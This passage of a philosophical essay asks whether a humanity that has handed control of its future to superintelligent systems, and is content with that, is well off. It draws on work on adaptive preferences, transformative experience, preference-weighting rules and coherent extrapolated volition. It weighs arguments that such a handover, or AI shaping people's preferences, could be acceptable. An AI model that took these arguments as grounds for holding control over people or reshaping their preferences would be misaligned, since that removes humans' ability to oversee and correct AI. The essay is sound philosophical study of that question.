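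On the transformation reading, Conitzer's argument gives us another reason to distrust our distaste for the served life. When we imagine that life, we probably picture more of what we already know, such as better medicine and longer holidays. Some of what the systems provide might be as hard for us to foresee as space travel is for an ant, and people might learn to value it only by living with it.

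The argument also limits what served people can tell us. They live with the results of the systems' decisions but do not share the systems' understanding, and Conitzer assumes that human minds stay roughly as they are. In one of the gentler memoirs, people leave the ant hills untouched and fill other planets with laboratories to protect them, though the ants do not know what a planet is. The ants could reliably report that life in the hill is good, but we could not learn from their contentment how people were using the rest of the galaxy. When served people ask the systems for reasons, they get true answers, but if Conitzer is right, they may not understand all of them. So they are good witnesses to daily life but much poorer ones to the large decisions they declined to make.

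Conitzer considers the possibility that machines will end up only somewhat ahead of people, who could then follow the machines' reasoning with enough effort and help. He sees little reason to be confident of this. If it were true, served people would be better judges of the large decisions, and we would be better able to imagine their lives.

### What disabled people's testimony supports

Outsiders often misjudge unfamiliar lives, and philosophers have studied this most closely in the case of disability. Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* describes growing evidence that disabled people report welfare no worse than other people's, and sometimes better. Villiger cites a similar finding that people with conditions such as paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people do when they imagine having those conditions.

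Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to explaining these reports by saying that disabled people have adapted, because one could use the same explanation to dismiss a man who is happy to be gay or a woman who is happy to be a woman. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes argues that people who disbelieve disabled witnesses often commit what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, giving a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. Most people in the 1950s considered it common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, and Barnes thinks this record should make us slower to trust common sense about disability. Someone who calls disabled people's satisfaction adaptive because disability is obviously bad assumes the point in dispute and dismisses the witnesses best placed to correct that assumption.

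Served people could make much the same complaint about a reader who assumes that nobody could flourish without authorship. Fricker's charge of injustice is harder to apply here, because served people are the whole of humanity and not a despised minority. But if outsiders have often been wrong about lives unlike their own, we should be less confident in our judgments about the served life too, even if nobody is being treated unjustly.

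Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, accepts much of this but asks how much the testimony can support. "I value being disabled" is a weaker claim than "my disability does not make me worse off", which is weaker than the same claim about disabled people in general. Marsh imagines a deaf woman called Anita, who is the best authority on whether she likes being deaf. But if she has never been able to hear, her experience alone cannot show that she would have been no better off hearing. A hearing man who says he would have been less happy deaf is also guessing. Marsh likewise feels sure that he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but doubts that he knows it.

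When served people say they do not want control, their claim is like Anita's claim that she values being deaf, and we have good reason to believe them. It does not follow that they are no worse off than a self-governing humanity would be, because they have never experienced self-government.

Begon adds that a person may judge her own well-being reliably and still misjudge what she is owed as a matter of justice. It may be best for a disabled student not to apply to universities that make no provision for her, but her satisfaction with that decision does not show that the universities are treating her fairly. Similarly, if people have a right to decide their common future, a served humanity's contentment could be excellent evidence of their well-being but poor evidence that nobody has wronged them.

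Marsh also discusses a hermit who has no desire or capacity to enjoy relationships with other people and says his way of life is merely different. Many people who would believe Anita would doubt the hermit, though Marsh has not heard an argument that makes him confident they are right to. Served people do not want to take part in governing their species. Whether we believe they are missing nothing important may depend on whether we think self-government is more like hearing or friendship.

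In the end Marsh favours more trust. Most people share the optimism and quick adaptation attributed to disabled people, so a sceptic who cites these traits as grounds for doubt should also doubt her own view of how her life is going. He adds that disbelief is morally risky because it could hurt and disrespect people who are telling the truth. The risk would be greater for served people if those with power over them disbelieved them, since those in power might force self-government on a population that was happy without it.

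### Finding out in advance

If outsiders could learn enough about the served life beforehand, the people living it would have no special authority. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that testimony can teach us a lot about experiences we have not had. In one of their examples, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look, so we can apparently know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like.

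Paul replies that a person who looks into the box for this reason is not choosing based on what the experience will be like. She is also relying on values that other people have assigned, which Paul thinks makes the choice less authentically her own. Villiger notes that Paul allows one exception, when science can predict very accurately how good or bad an experience will be. A person can authentically decide on that basis, so she can refuse heroin without having tried it.

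Authenticity matters less when we are weighing evidence about a served humanity than when we are choosing how to live. The mystery box was meant as an objection to Paul, but it also helps the transformation reading. Defenders of that reading want us to believe people who live the served life when they say it is good, although we can't fully imagine that life, and the box shows how believing them could be reasonable.

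A different objection is that we *can* imagine the served life. Villiger describes a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Other philosophers argue that people can draw on similar experiences, so someone who helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Most people today have a similar basis for imagining the served life, because other people already make nearly all the large decisions that affect them. A citizen of a well-run country who has never voted knows quite a lot about living with decisions she had no part in. In the served life no human makes those decisions, but this might make little difference to how an ordinary day feels.

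If so, living the served life teaches people less that we don't already know than becoming a vampire would. Our distaste for their life would then be better informed than the transformation reading assumes. But we would also have to admit that we object to something other than how the life feels, and served people's experience gives them no obvious advantage over us in judging that.

Statistics would help less than testimony or imagination. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that a general figure may not apply to a particular person. Suppose that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one does not know that her own chance is a half. Likewise, the served life might suit people born into it but not present-day people who moved into it, having grown up valuing self-government. Ullmann-Margalit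 remarks that marriage is rare in one person's life but common in the world, so anyone thinking of marrying can learn from many other couples. Humanity has no reports from other civilisations that have handed over their future, so it has no such figures to consult.

### Whether the bite explains the praise

The woman in Paul's example has another reason to hesitate. The bite may make everyone enthusiastic about being a vampire, however bad it is to be one. If so, her friends' praise is no evidence that being a vampire is good, and more friends agreeing wouldn't change that, because the bite produced all their opinions.

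Applying this objection to every experience that changes people's tastes would discredit a lot of ordinary testimony. A father loves his daughter because he had her, and people come to love difficult music by listening to it, but we don't ignore what they tell us about fatherhood or music. Experience often changes what people care about by teaching them something. The philosopher David Sobel, whom Villiger quotes, describes experiences that make people appreciate the importance of facts they already knew. A defender of the transformation reading can say that served people changed in this way, while an opponent will say that they changed the way people do when a bite turns them into vampires.

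Complaints are one way to tell the difference from outside. If living with a disability made people approve of it regardless of what it was like, disabled people would not complain about it, but some do. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes her bones break easily, as saying that she hates her disability but not her life. He also cites a survey in which 58 per cent of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, did not want to be resuscitated after a cardiac arrest. Marsh uses this mixed testimony to question the claim that disabled people in general are no worse off. But the complaints also make disabled people who say they are satisfied more believable, because they show that disability does not automatically produce approval.

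We can ask the same about served people. A large majority turned down control, so some people presumably wanted it. If people had also argued with the systems for years about forests and new towns, and sometimes called a decision foolish, but still preferred the arrangement as a whole, their approval would look much more like a judgement. If they had praised every decision, they would be more like the vampire's friends. But even habitual critics might have a blind spot about control itself, as Nussbaum thought Jayamma had about her unfair pay.

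Sometimes a change of heart involves no obvious mistake before or after. Ullmann-Margalit heard of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had them. He eventually had a child and became boring in just the way he had predicted, but he was happy. His earlier reluctance therefore can't be put down to ignorance of how he would change. He seems to have been glad to have the very preferences he had once not wanted to acquire. Ullmann-Margalit asks how we should decide whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf we would be answering.

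## The case that each reading holds at a different time

Before he had a child, the father in Ullmann-Margalit's story may have been right not to want to become like his friends, and afterwards he may have been right to be glad that he had become like them. His reluctance was a *prospective judgement* of the change in his preferences, made before it happened, and his gladness was a *retrospective judgement*, made afterwards.

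Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one of these standpoints and unobjectionable from the other. If her argument applies to a humanity served by superintelligence, people today could be right to avoid that life even though the people living it are right to value it.

### Bad to acquire, good to satisfy

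Living with few options for years can be a transformative experience and can also produce adaptive preferences. Terlazzo bases her argument on this overlap.

Suppose Miriam is twelve and loves astronomy. Her village does not send girls to secondary school, so she stays at home, learns to run a household and gradually comes to love doing so. At fifty she is proud of her garden, her cooking and her place in the village, and she never thinks about astronomy.

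Two of Terlazzo's claims fit this case. When Miriam was twelve, it might have been better for her to go to school and become an astronomer. At fifty, keeping house may be better for her than astronomy would now be, because she is no longer the person astronomy would have suited. The complaint against the village must be that a better change was available, since Miriam would have grown into someone new on either path.

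Terlazzo argues that both claims are true under the most widely defended theories of well-being, which disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The table applies five of these theories to Miriam.

| What makes a life go well | Before the change, at twelve | After the change, at fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Astronomy would bring her more enjoyment over her life | She enjoys keeping house, and lectures would bore her |
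| Getting what one wants | Astronomy would satisfy a want she already has and open up others | Keeping house is what she wants |
| Authentic satisfaction: being content with one's life, with good information and a mind of one's own | At school she would learn about more ways to live before settling on one | She has thought about her life and approves of it, and a change would leave her dissatisfied |
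| Ideal desire: what a better-informed version of oneself would want for one | Knowing both lives, that version would want her to study | Knowing what she is like now, it would want her to keep the life that suits her |
| Objective list: having goods such as knowledge and friendship | Astronomy would give her more knowledge and achievement | She gets more from activities she cares about than from ones she does without interest |

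Some of the theories support the later verdict better than others. If all that matters is pleasure or getting what one wants, the verdict follows almost immediately, because Miriam now enjoys and wants the life she has. It is harder to defend on an objective list theory, which counts knowledge as good for people whether or not they care about it. A defender would have to say that people gain little knowledge, or little of the other goods on the list, from things that don't interest them. At fifty, for example, Miriam might sit through a year of astronomy lectures and remember almost nothing.

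The difficulty matters because people who value authorship often place it on an objective list of goods. If people must care about governing to benefit from it, returning control to a population that finds assemblies tedious would do them little good. But if authorship benefits people however they feel about it, people served by superintelligence are still missing something, and the change in their preferences has not made up for it.

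How much the later preference should count may also depend on how far it has spread through a person's life. Dorsey allows that a preference can begin as an adaptation and become deep, so that many of the person's other values and plans depend on it. Miriam's love of keeping house is deep in this way, because her friendships, her standing in the village and her idea of a good day all depend on it. If she gave it up at fifty, she would lose most of what she values.

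Served people's indifference to control seems shallower, because few people build a life around not wanting to run something. They probably hold their families, towns, religions and hobbies dear, and most of these could survive a return to human government. They would therefore sacrifice much less than Miriam if they lost their indifference, which gives it a weaker claim to protection. An exception would be a population that had built its whole idea of maturity around leaving decisions to others, as a monastic order builds its life around obedience.

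Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more generally. Zinke cites him in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* to support the view that people should sometimes change their wants to fit the facts. Zinke's example is Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and no lessons will help. Her parents would do better to interest her in painting or sport than to leave her wanting something she cannot have. Bruckner puts particular weight on changes that a person endorses on reflection. Served people seem to meet this condition, since they have discussed the offer of control for years and still approve of how they live.

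But it makes sense for Ann to change partly because her dream is out of reach. Zinke considers a rule for such cases: satisfy people's existing preferences first, and change only those that nobody can satisfy. Under this rule, the generations who handed over control could reasonably have stopped wanting it if human government had become unworkable alongside machines that thought far faster. By the same rule, they should have kept control if human government was still workable.

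### The teenage mother

People can correctly predict that they will be glad of a change and still have no good reason to make it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking about conceiving a child. She knows that motherhood would be easier when she is older and that a child now would make it much harder to get a good education. But she also knows that if she has the child, she will love him and not wish she had waited. From this she concludes that she should conceive now.

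Her reasoning is clearly bad, but it looks just like good reasoning. Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and this helped her see that she should.

Harman argues that the girl, once she is a mother, can reasonably prefer that the child she has should exist. Love need not distort her judgement, since she may see quite clearly that things would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. Her preference rests on love for a particular person. At fourteen she does not yet have that love, so the same preference would not be reasonable for her then.

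Harman uses the case to reject the tempting principle that if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference in the future, and will be no worse at judging then than she is now, she should adopt that preference now. The matching principle for beliefs is more plausible because the aim of belief is always truth, whereas what a person can reasonably want depends on whom she loves and what she has become.

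Which preference is reasonable can even depend on the date. Harman discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a patient who wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether he had a very painful operation the day before or is about to have a milder one. He hopes he had the more painful one, because then it would be over. On the Thursday before, he would have chosen the milder one. Harman thinks both preferences can be reasonable.

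If the girl waits until her twenties and has a son called Tommy, she will be glad that she waited. A critic might say that her only mistake is to overlook that she would be glad either way. Harman accepts this but thinks it misses part of the problem. People who would be happy with whatever they chose tend to conclude that they cannot go wrong, but it would be unreasonable for this girl to conceive at fourteen, even though she would be glad she had.

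Harman says that the mother's preference is reasonable, but allows that her life may be worse than the one she could have had. Terlazzo goes further about the time after the change, saying that satisfying an acquired preference can be better for a person, as she now is, than the alternative would be.

### What served people are glad about

Harman thinks that if a person would be glad to have made a choice, this is usually a sign that the choice is a good one. She lists several exceptions. The gladness may be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, or the person may be glad only because they are attached to someone or can't identify with who they would otherwise have been.

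Attachment may well explain why served people are glad that their ancestors gave up control. Deception does not explain it, because their schools are honest and their machines truthful. A served woman might be thinking of her husband and daughter, who would not exist if history had gone differently. She may also be unable to see herself in the busy town delegate she might have been. Either reaction would be reasonable, but neither would show that her ancestors chose well.

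Her refusal of the systems' offer is better evidence, because it concerns the future. Accepting control next year would not remove her husband or daughter from the world, so her attachment to them, which explains why she does not regret the past, does little to explain why she doesn't want to govern. Harman's point about identification still has some force, since the woman may turn down the offer only because she cannot picture herself enjoying politics. Some experience of governing might change that.

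Harman's later paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), discusses the worry that parents are unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood. When asked whether having children was a good idea, they may think of how glad they are that their own children exist, and overlook that they could reasonably be glad even if the decision was poor. People served by superintelligence could make the same mistake when they praise the handover. An interviewer would learn more by asking how absorbing they find their days, or what they would change.

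The served life also resembles a case of Harman's that involves no loved one. A woman considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others call her laziness. Army life would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she knows she would come to value these changes. Harman denies that this gives the woman good reason to join, though Harman admits the mistake is less obvious than the teenager's. Humanity could likewise predict that its descendants would come to value being governed well, but it could predict the same about many other ways of life, including some bad ones.

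### If people could change again

Terlazzo reaches a verdict on the later self by comparing the life a person has come to want with what the alternative would now be worth to her. The verdict often depends on the person being unable to transform again. Miriam is a housekeeper at fifty, and nobody in her village can turn her into an enthusiastic astronomer, so she must choose between a life that suits her and one that does not.

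Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping house is worth 7 to her and that astronomy, taken up without enthusiasm, is worth 2. A year of retraining could revive her old passion, after which astronomy would be worth 9. Even if the unpleasantness of that year subtracted 1, she would end up with 8, so retraining would be better for her than continuing to keep house.

Superintelligent systems might offer something similar to a whole population. They could first let a town manage its own river, and later the valley around it, until people who had expected to find government tedious came to enjoy it. The people they serve would then be facing a new change as well as looking back on an old one, and the fact that their life suits them now would no longer be enough to show what was best for them.

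Lemaire (2020) gives another reason to look beyond people's present contentment in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*. On some theories, things are good for a person because she has a favourable attitude towards them. Some philosophers want such theories to erase or replace adaptive attitudes. Lemaire thinks this is a mistake and argues that a theory can take those attitudes at face value and still explain why a person's well-being is not limited to fulfilling them.

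The teenage mother has less room to change course than people served by superintelligence would. Parents who give up a child for adoption have still become biological parents, as IAI's *Choosing the self we want to be* points out. Served people who took up self-government could keep nearly everyone and everything they love, provided the systems' offer remained open.

But if the systems could change served people's distaste for governing that easily, they could also change present-day people's attachment to control and distaste for the served life. We also can't recommend retraining served people just because they would be glad of it afterwards, since Harman criticises that reasoning. In Miriam's case, I stipulated that astronomy would be worth 9 without assuming anything about whether she would be glad.

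 For authorship, someone would have to show that the self-governing life really was worth more.

Retraining would also mean that the systems were again shaping what people want. Those who care most about authorship may not be satisfied with a taste for independence that people learned from their guardians, although most children learn independence from their parents.

### People with no earlier self to harm

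At twelve Miriam loved astronomy, but she lost interest and her village did nothing to prevent it. Unlike Miriam, people born after the handover have no earlier selves for whom the change was bad, because they never wanted control.

A defender of the prospective standpoint can reply that this standpoint does not require an earlier self with preferences. Harman imagines parents deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. Stevie has no opinion about it. Without the implant he would probably grow up happy and be glad that he was deaf, and his parents would be glad too. Harman thinks the parents should still choose the implant, because deafness limits a person's possibilities.

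Many deaf advocates reject that claim, and Harman acknowledges the controversy. But her point about gladness does not depend on the claim. Even if deafness is no worse than hearing, the parents cannot show this by predicting that Stevie will be glad, because his gladness would come from a character he does not yet have.

Children in a served world also begin life with no view about control, and their upbringing helps determine whether they will want it. If the whole species has lost authorship, no upbringing can give it to one child, and a child who learned to long for control would only be frustrated. Kind parents would have good reason to raise a contented child, as they might have in Miriam's village, so any objection has to be to the arrangement that leaves parents with this choice.

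Served people also differ from Stevie in that most of them would not exist in an authored future. A different history brings different couples together, so after a hundred and fifty years it would contain almost entirely different people. Similarly, if Harman's teenager waits, she will have a different child, so the child she has at fourteen cannot complain that she should have given him a better life by waiting.

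Harman nevertheless thinks the girl should wait. Someone could likewise think that humanity should keep control even if losing it would harm nobody born afterwards. That would be a claim about which future is better, or about what people today owe themselves or later generations. Terlazzo's argument concerns what is good for one person whose preferences change. It applies to the generations who lived through the handover, but it would apply to their descendants only if we treated humanity as a single long-lived person.

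### Weighing earlier and later judgements

If we do treat humanity in that way and think that both standpoints count, we need a way to combine them. Strohmaier and Messerli explain in *Preference Change* that, for most of its history, decision theory assumed that people's preferences stay the same. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a rule for people whose values change. For each option, the person takes the value that each of her earlier and later selves puts on it, multiplies that value by a weight for how much that self should count, and adds up the results. She chooses the option with the highest total.

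The following example uses invented numbers. Present-day people rate an authored future 10 and a served future 4. People who grow up in the authored future rate it 8, and people who grow up in the served future rate theirs 9. If present people have weight *p*, later people have the remaining weight, 1 − *p*, and the totals are:

- Authored future: 10*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 2*p*
- Served future: 4*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 5*p*

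The authored future wins when 8 + 2*p* is greater than 9 − 5*p*, which happens when *p*, the weight given to present people, is greater than 1/7, or about 0.14. This threshold is low because present people rate the served future at only 4. If they rated it 7, *p* would have to be greater than 1/4.

The calculation treats a point on one group's scale as equal to a point on another's. Served people might give high ratings easily because they have known little hardship. If their 9 were equivalent to a 7 from people in the authored future, the served future would score 7 − 3*p*, and the authored future would score higher whatever the weights. If their 9 were worth 12, the authored future would score higher only when *p* was above 0.4.

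The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing lives by imagining ourselves in other people's place. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* objects that this fails if the other person has traits we could not acquire without becoming someone else. A present-day reader may be unable to take on a served person's complete indifference to control and still be herself. If so, she cannot use Harsanyi's method to check what the 9 means.

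The groups may not have definite ratings to compare. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that someone choosing a film from a streaming service probably doesn't have a settled preference between every pair of films. People are even less likely to have a precise opinion of an entire civilisation.

The gap between 8 and 9 could also mislead us. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would be more intensely glad of her decision than if she had prudently decided against it, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does. She still should not have the child. Similarly, served people might be more enthusiastic about their future than self-governing people are about theirs, without having the better future.

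Treating generations as selves raises a further problem. A woman who gives weight to her later self is balancing her own interests at different times, and she will live with the result. When one generation decides for the next, other people bear the consequences, so the choice of *p* becomes a question of fairness. It may be reasonable for her to give less weight to a future self who hardly resembles her, but it is much harder to justify giving other people less weight because they are unlike us.

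If everyone counted equally, *p* would be the present generation's share of all the people involved. Once later people outnumbered present people by more than six to one, *p* would fall below 1/7 and the served future would win. Given enough centuries, this would happen almost automatically, and present people's objections would hardly matter.

Paul's account of transformative choice suggests two objections to any rule of this kind. The first is that, as with the vampire's bite, a person cannot know in advance how her later self will rate her life. The second is that even if somebody told her the ratings, she would be choosing like an administrator with several clients, when she wanted to decide from her own point of view who to become. The second objection is weaker when the later selves are other people, since we often should step outside our own point of view when our decisions affect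 others. But the first still applies, because present-day people would have to guess how served people would rate their lives.

Pettigrew's rule, applied in this simple way, also favours futures that make people easy to please. Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes her want an even number. People attached to the machine would presumably rate their future 10. Even if present people rated it 0, it would score 10 − 10*p* and outscore the authored future whenever *p* was below 1/6. By this measure, the machine does slightly better against authorship than the served life does.

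People today might object that they want their descendants to keep caring about control. Zinke replies to a similar objection that a thorough change of preferences would start with people's preferences about preferences, so that there would be none of these left to violate. A gradual handover could have this effect without anyone intending it. Parents might first stop minding whether their children cared about politics, and a generation later the children might stop caring.

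Zinke suspects that preference satisfaction alone cannot explain what is wrong with the machine. The explanation seems to involve autonomy, or people's authorship of their own preferences. Someone using Pettigrew's rule could therefore refuse to count ratings formed in the wrong way, but would need an account of which ways are wrong. Researchers who build formal models of AI systems that influence people's preferences need one too.

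Even if we exclude such ratings, people could disagree about *p*. Present-day people might claim a third of the weight because they have to make the decision, while served people might allow them only a twentieth because so many more people will live with the result. In the example, a weight of a third favours authorship and a twentieth favours service. Averaging the two proposals would not settle the matter, because we would first have to decide how much weight to give each group's proposal.

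## The case that reflection gives no single verdict

Present-day people and people served by superintelligence might never agree on how much weight each group's ratings deserve. A natural way to settle the disagreement is to ask what they would all think if they knew more and reasoned better. The fourth position is that this question may have no answer, though the adaptation and transformation readings both assume it has one.

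The difficulty is easy to miss in simple cases. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. A friend who knew this would not feel she had helped Fred by handing him box A, since he would ask for box B if he knew what she knows. Better information corrects Fred's choice of box but does not change his wish for a diamond.

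People might revise the wish for authorship itself. On the view that Carlsmith examines, what is valuable for a person depends on the outcome of her reflection. We then have no independent value to check a method of reflecting against, so we can't judge the method by how often it gets the value right.

We also can't just require that reflection leave people's values alone. Programmers could give a robot the single goal of making paperclips, then increase its knowledge without changing that goal. Carlsmith thinks humans have no such separate goal. Their values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits and often conflict. Many people like being in charge and also like being looked after, and any process that makes their values consistent has to favour one of these.

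### Where the extrapolated people would live

In his essay, Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence first act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The system would predict these wishes from detailed models of people's minds and act on them where they agreed. To explain how this would work, Yudkowsky describes giving a person new knowledge, letting her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

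But if she spent the fifty years in a self-governing country, she would know the served life only from descriptions, much as served schoolchildren know about parliaments. If L. A. Paul is right, some knowledge of that life comes only from living it, so "knew more" seems to require that she live it. Living it might also change what she cares about, however, and then we would be taking the verdict of someone with different values.

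Carlsmith gives two examples of this problem. In one, a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Would her ideal self have read it? She now thinks of the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes. In the other, people who spend time in a bliss-producing machine come to regard that time as the highest good. They may have discovered how good bliss is, or they may have become addicted. To decide either case, we would need an account of legitimate value change, meaning change that does not undermine the authority of the new values.

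Which people the proposal starts from also depends on when the system is run. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, starts from "currently existing humans" and has the system act to the extent that most of them would want the same things. Today those humans are people who grew up under human government, but after a hundred and fifty years of service they would all be people served by superintelligence.

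The table shows one way the results could turn out. The entries are guesses, chosen to illustrate the problem.

| Who reflects | With information and argument only | After also living the other life for fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day people | Reject the served life, because they still care about deciding | Accept it, because they no longer miss control |
| Served people | Accept the served life, because governing still sounds like a chore | Reject it, because they have come to enjoy governing |

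The four entries above don't all agree, so reflection gives different answers depending on who reflects and how. Carlsmith calls this kind of problem indeterminacy. If all four agreed, reflection would give a single verdict, at least as far as these two differences are concerned.

The served people had a good education and years of debate but no experience of governing, so their actual refusal is closest to the lower left entry and is quite good evidence about it. Whether it is also evidence about the other three depends on how far the four would agree, and both readings assume that agreement.

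The most informative comparison is between the two entries on the right, because both groups would by then have known both lives, but in opposite orders. If they agreed, neither their upbringing nor which life came last could explain the agreement. If each group preferred the life it had lived most recently, as in the table, we would suspect that it had just got used to that life.

### Asking people how they want to reflect

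If people chose their own method, each group might confirm the opinion it started with. The 2004 proposal allows this choice, since it calls for our wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Present-day people might refuse to count fifty years of being served, just as they would refuse to count fifty years on heroin. Served people, who have already turned down a chance to govern, might see no reason to count fifty years of governing. Each group would then choose the method on the left of the table.

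Carlsmith objects that it is circular to choose the method people would want if they had already reflected well. It is like defining the best voting system as the one people would elect under the best voting system. A method also needs more than the approval of the people who have gone through it. Someone who had lived the served life for fifty years would probably be glad that those years counted, but competent brainwashing could make people equally glad.

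Yudkowsky recognizes the circle in asking what we would count as wisdom if we were wiser. He says we have to begin with something more definite, such as greater knowledge and faster thought, and use the result to improve the method. This avoids the circle, but he allows that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. He doesn't much mind, as long as humanity ends up in "a Nice Place to Live". That standard is little help here, because the authored and served futures might both meet it.

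### Whether reflection would converge

People who expect reflection to converge can say that fifty years is far too short. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, sets out several arguments for their view before rejecting them. One is that people with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy. Another is that many of their moral disputes turn out to be about facts, which superintelligent advisers could settle while also pointing out errors in reasoning. The essay also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If so, our failure to agree so far would be weak evidence of what better minds would conclude.

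Forethought replies that people may agree about health and autonomy because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that this agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. The same could easily happen with authorship. People who want it only as protection and people who value it for its own sake can both defend elections until machines look after everyone well.

The essay also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could move further apart as they reflect more. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Better advisers would not necessarily lead people to agree, because two people could make no factual or logical mistakes and still differ over how much to trust their first intuitions or how far they were willing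 to let reflection take them.

These arguments are weaker against agreement about authorship than against agreement about what a nearly ideal future would contain, which is the kind Forethought has in mind. Two people who both wanted only to maximise happiness might still disagree about which experiences were best and what sort of brain should have them. Whether humanity should direct its own future is a much coarser question. People could agree about it while disagreeing about most other things, just as Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his possible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks. But nobody today is tempted by a life of eating bricks, whereas many thoughtful people would give up some control for greater safety.

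Convergence is also more likely if there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Disagreement among the four entries in the table would then suggest that somebody had made a mistake that better reasoning might correct. But Forethought warns that the correct view might seem so strange that people would not want to act on it. Carlsmith similarly worries that an idealized version of himself, with all the relevant information, might need a brain the size of a galaxy and might prefer a universe of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The actual Carlsmith could not follow the reasons for this, and might prefer a world of happy puppies. If all four groups agreed about authorship only after becoming that strange, it is not obvious why present-day or served people should defer to them.

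Someone unsure whether reflection converges might still bet that it does. If it converges, people who ignore it will miss the right answer, and if it doesn't, no answer is wrong, so people lose nothing by deferring to it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that this bet makes sense only for people whose values are still unsettled. Someone who already cares deeply about humanity's control over its future could lose a great deal by giving up that control on the advice of one method of reflection among many.

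Yudkowsky suggests two rules for cases in which reflection does not converge. Where the outcome depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the system should leave options open and wait. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though before finishing the essay he came to doubt that this second rule belonged in the system's first version. The second rule counts against handing over control today, but among people already served by a superintelligence it tends to protect the existing arrangement, because returning control would be the drastic change.

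The advice to keep options open counts equally against a handover that nobody can reverse and a refusal that nobody can take back. So reflection might not settle the choice between authorship and the served life, but still give grounds to criticize the served people for making their answer final, unless leaving the offer open was itself dangerous.

### Deciding instead of predicting

Carlsmith's third problem is passivity. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. If she asks what she should do now, the answer is whatever she would do in her current situation. She has nobody better informed to consult, so she has to decide for herself. Carlsmith thinks people have to make choices like this throughout their reflection, such as which books and advisers to trust.

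This is especially awkward for authorship. Suppose people asked a superintelligence to predict whether they would want to direct their own future, and then did whatever it predicted. Even if it predicted that they would, they would have left a machine to settle who directs it. Yudkowsky has a related concern that the system would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its internal reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He also expects that as people grow wiser, their direct votes could replace the system's predictions.

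People could instead set out to become a species that directs its own future without first establishing that they would want to. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes how an individual can do something similar. A man who forces himself to keep going to the opera may be unable to say what is good about it. He goes partly for reasons he already understands, such as an evening with friends, and partly because he suspects the music has something in it that he can't yet hear. Callard calls such a person an aspirant, someone who acts on reasons they only partly grasp and expects to understand them better once they have acquired the value.

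Callard developed this account to answer a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they do not follow, it is hard to see how the change could be her own doing. Callard answers by treating the later self as the authority. The man at the opera is trying to understand what a lover of opera understands, not designing his future self to suit his present tastes. The opera lover's standards determine whether his early efforts succeed.

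Humanity has directed its own future only partly and untidily, so people who value authorship may not fully know what they are hoping for. Callard's account suggests that they could still reasonably pursue it and learn its value along the way. They would be working towards a particular value, unlike someone who makes a transformative choice, as Paul suggests, to discover who she will become, and unlike people who drift into the served life without trying to become anything.

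But people could aspire to the served life as well. A religious novice may work for years to value obedience, and a whole society might do the same. Since the later self sets the standard, self-governing people and served people would each judge their ancestors' efforts by the values they themselves had come to hold. Callard explains how people can work towards a value they do not yet fully have, but not which value they should choose.

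### Making a choice that changes you

Chang distinguishes two ways a choice can transform someone. In an event-based transformative choice, an event that results from the choice changes her, as years of looking after a child might. In a choice-based one, she changes herself by making the choice. The small delegations that led to the served life were event-based, if they were transformative choices at all, because it was their effects that changed people.

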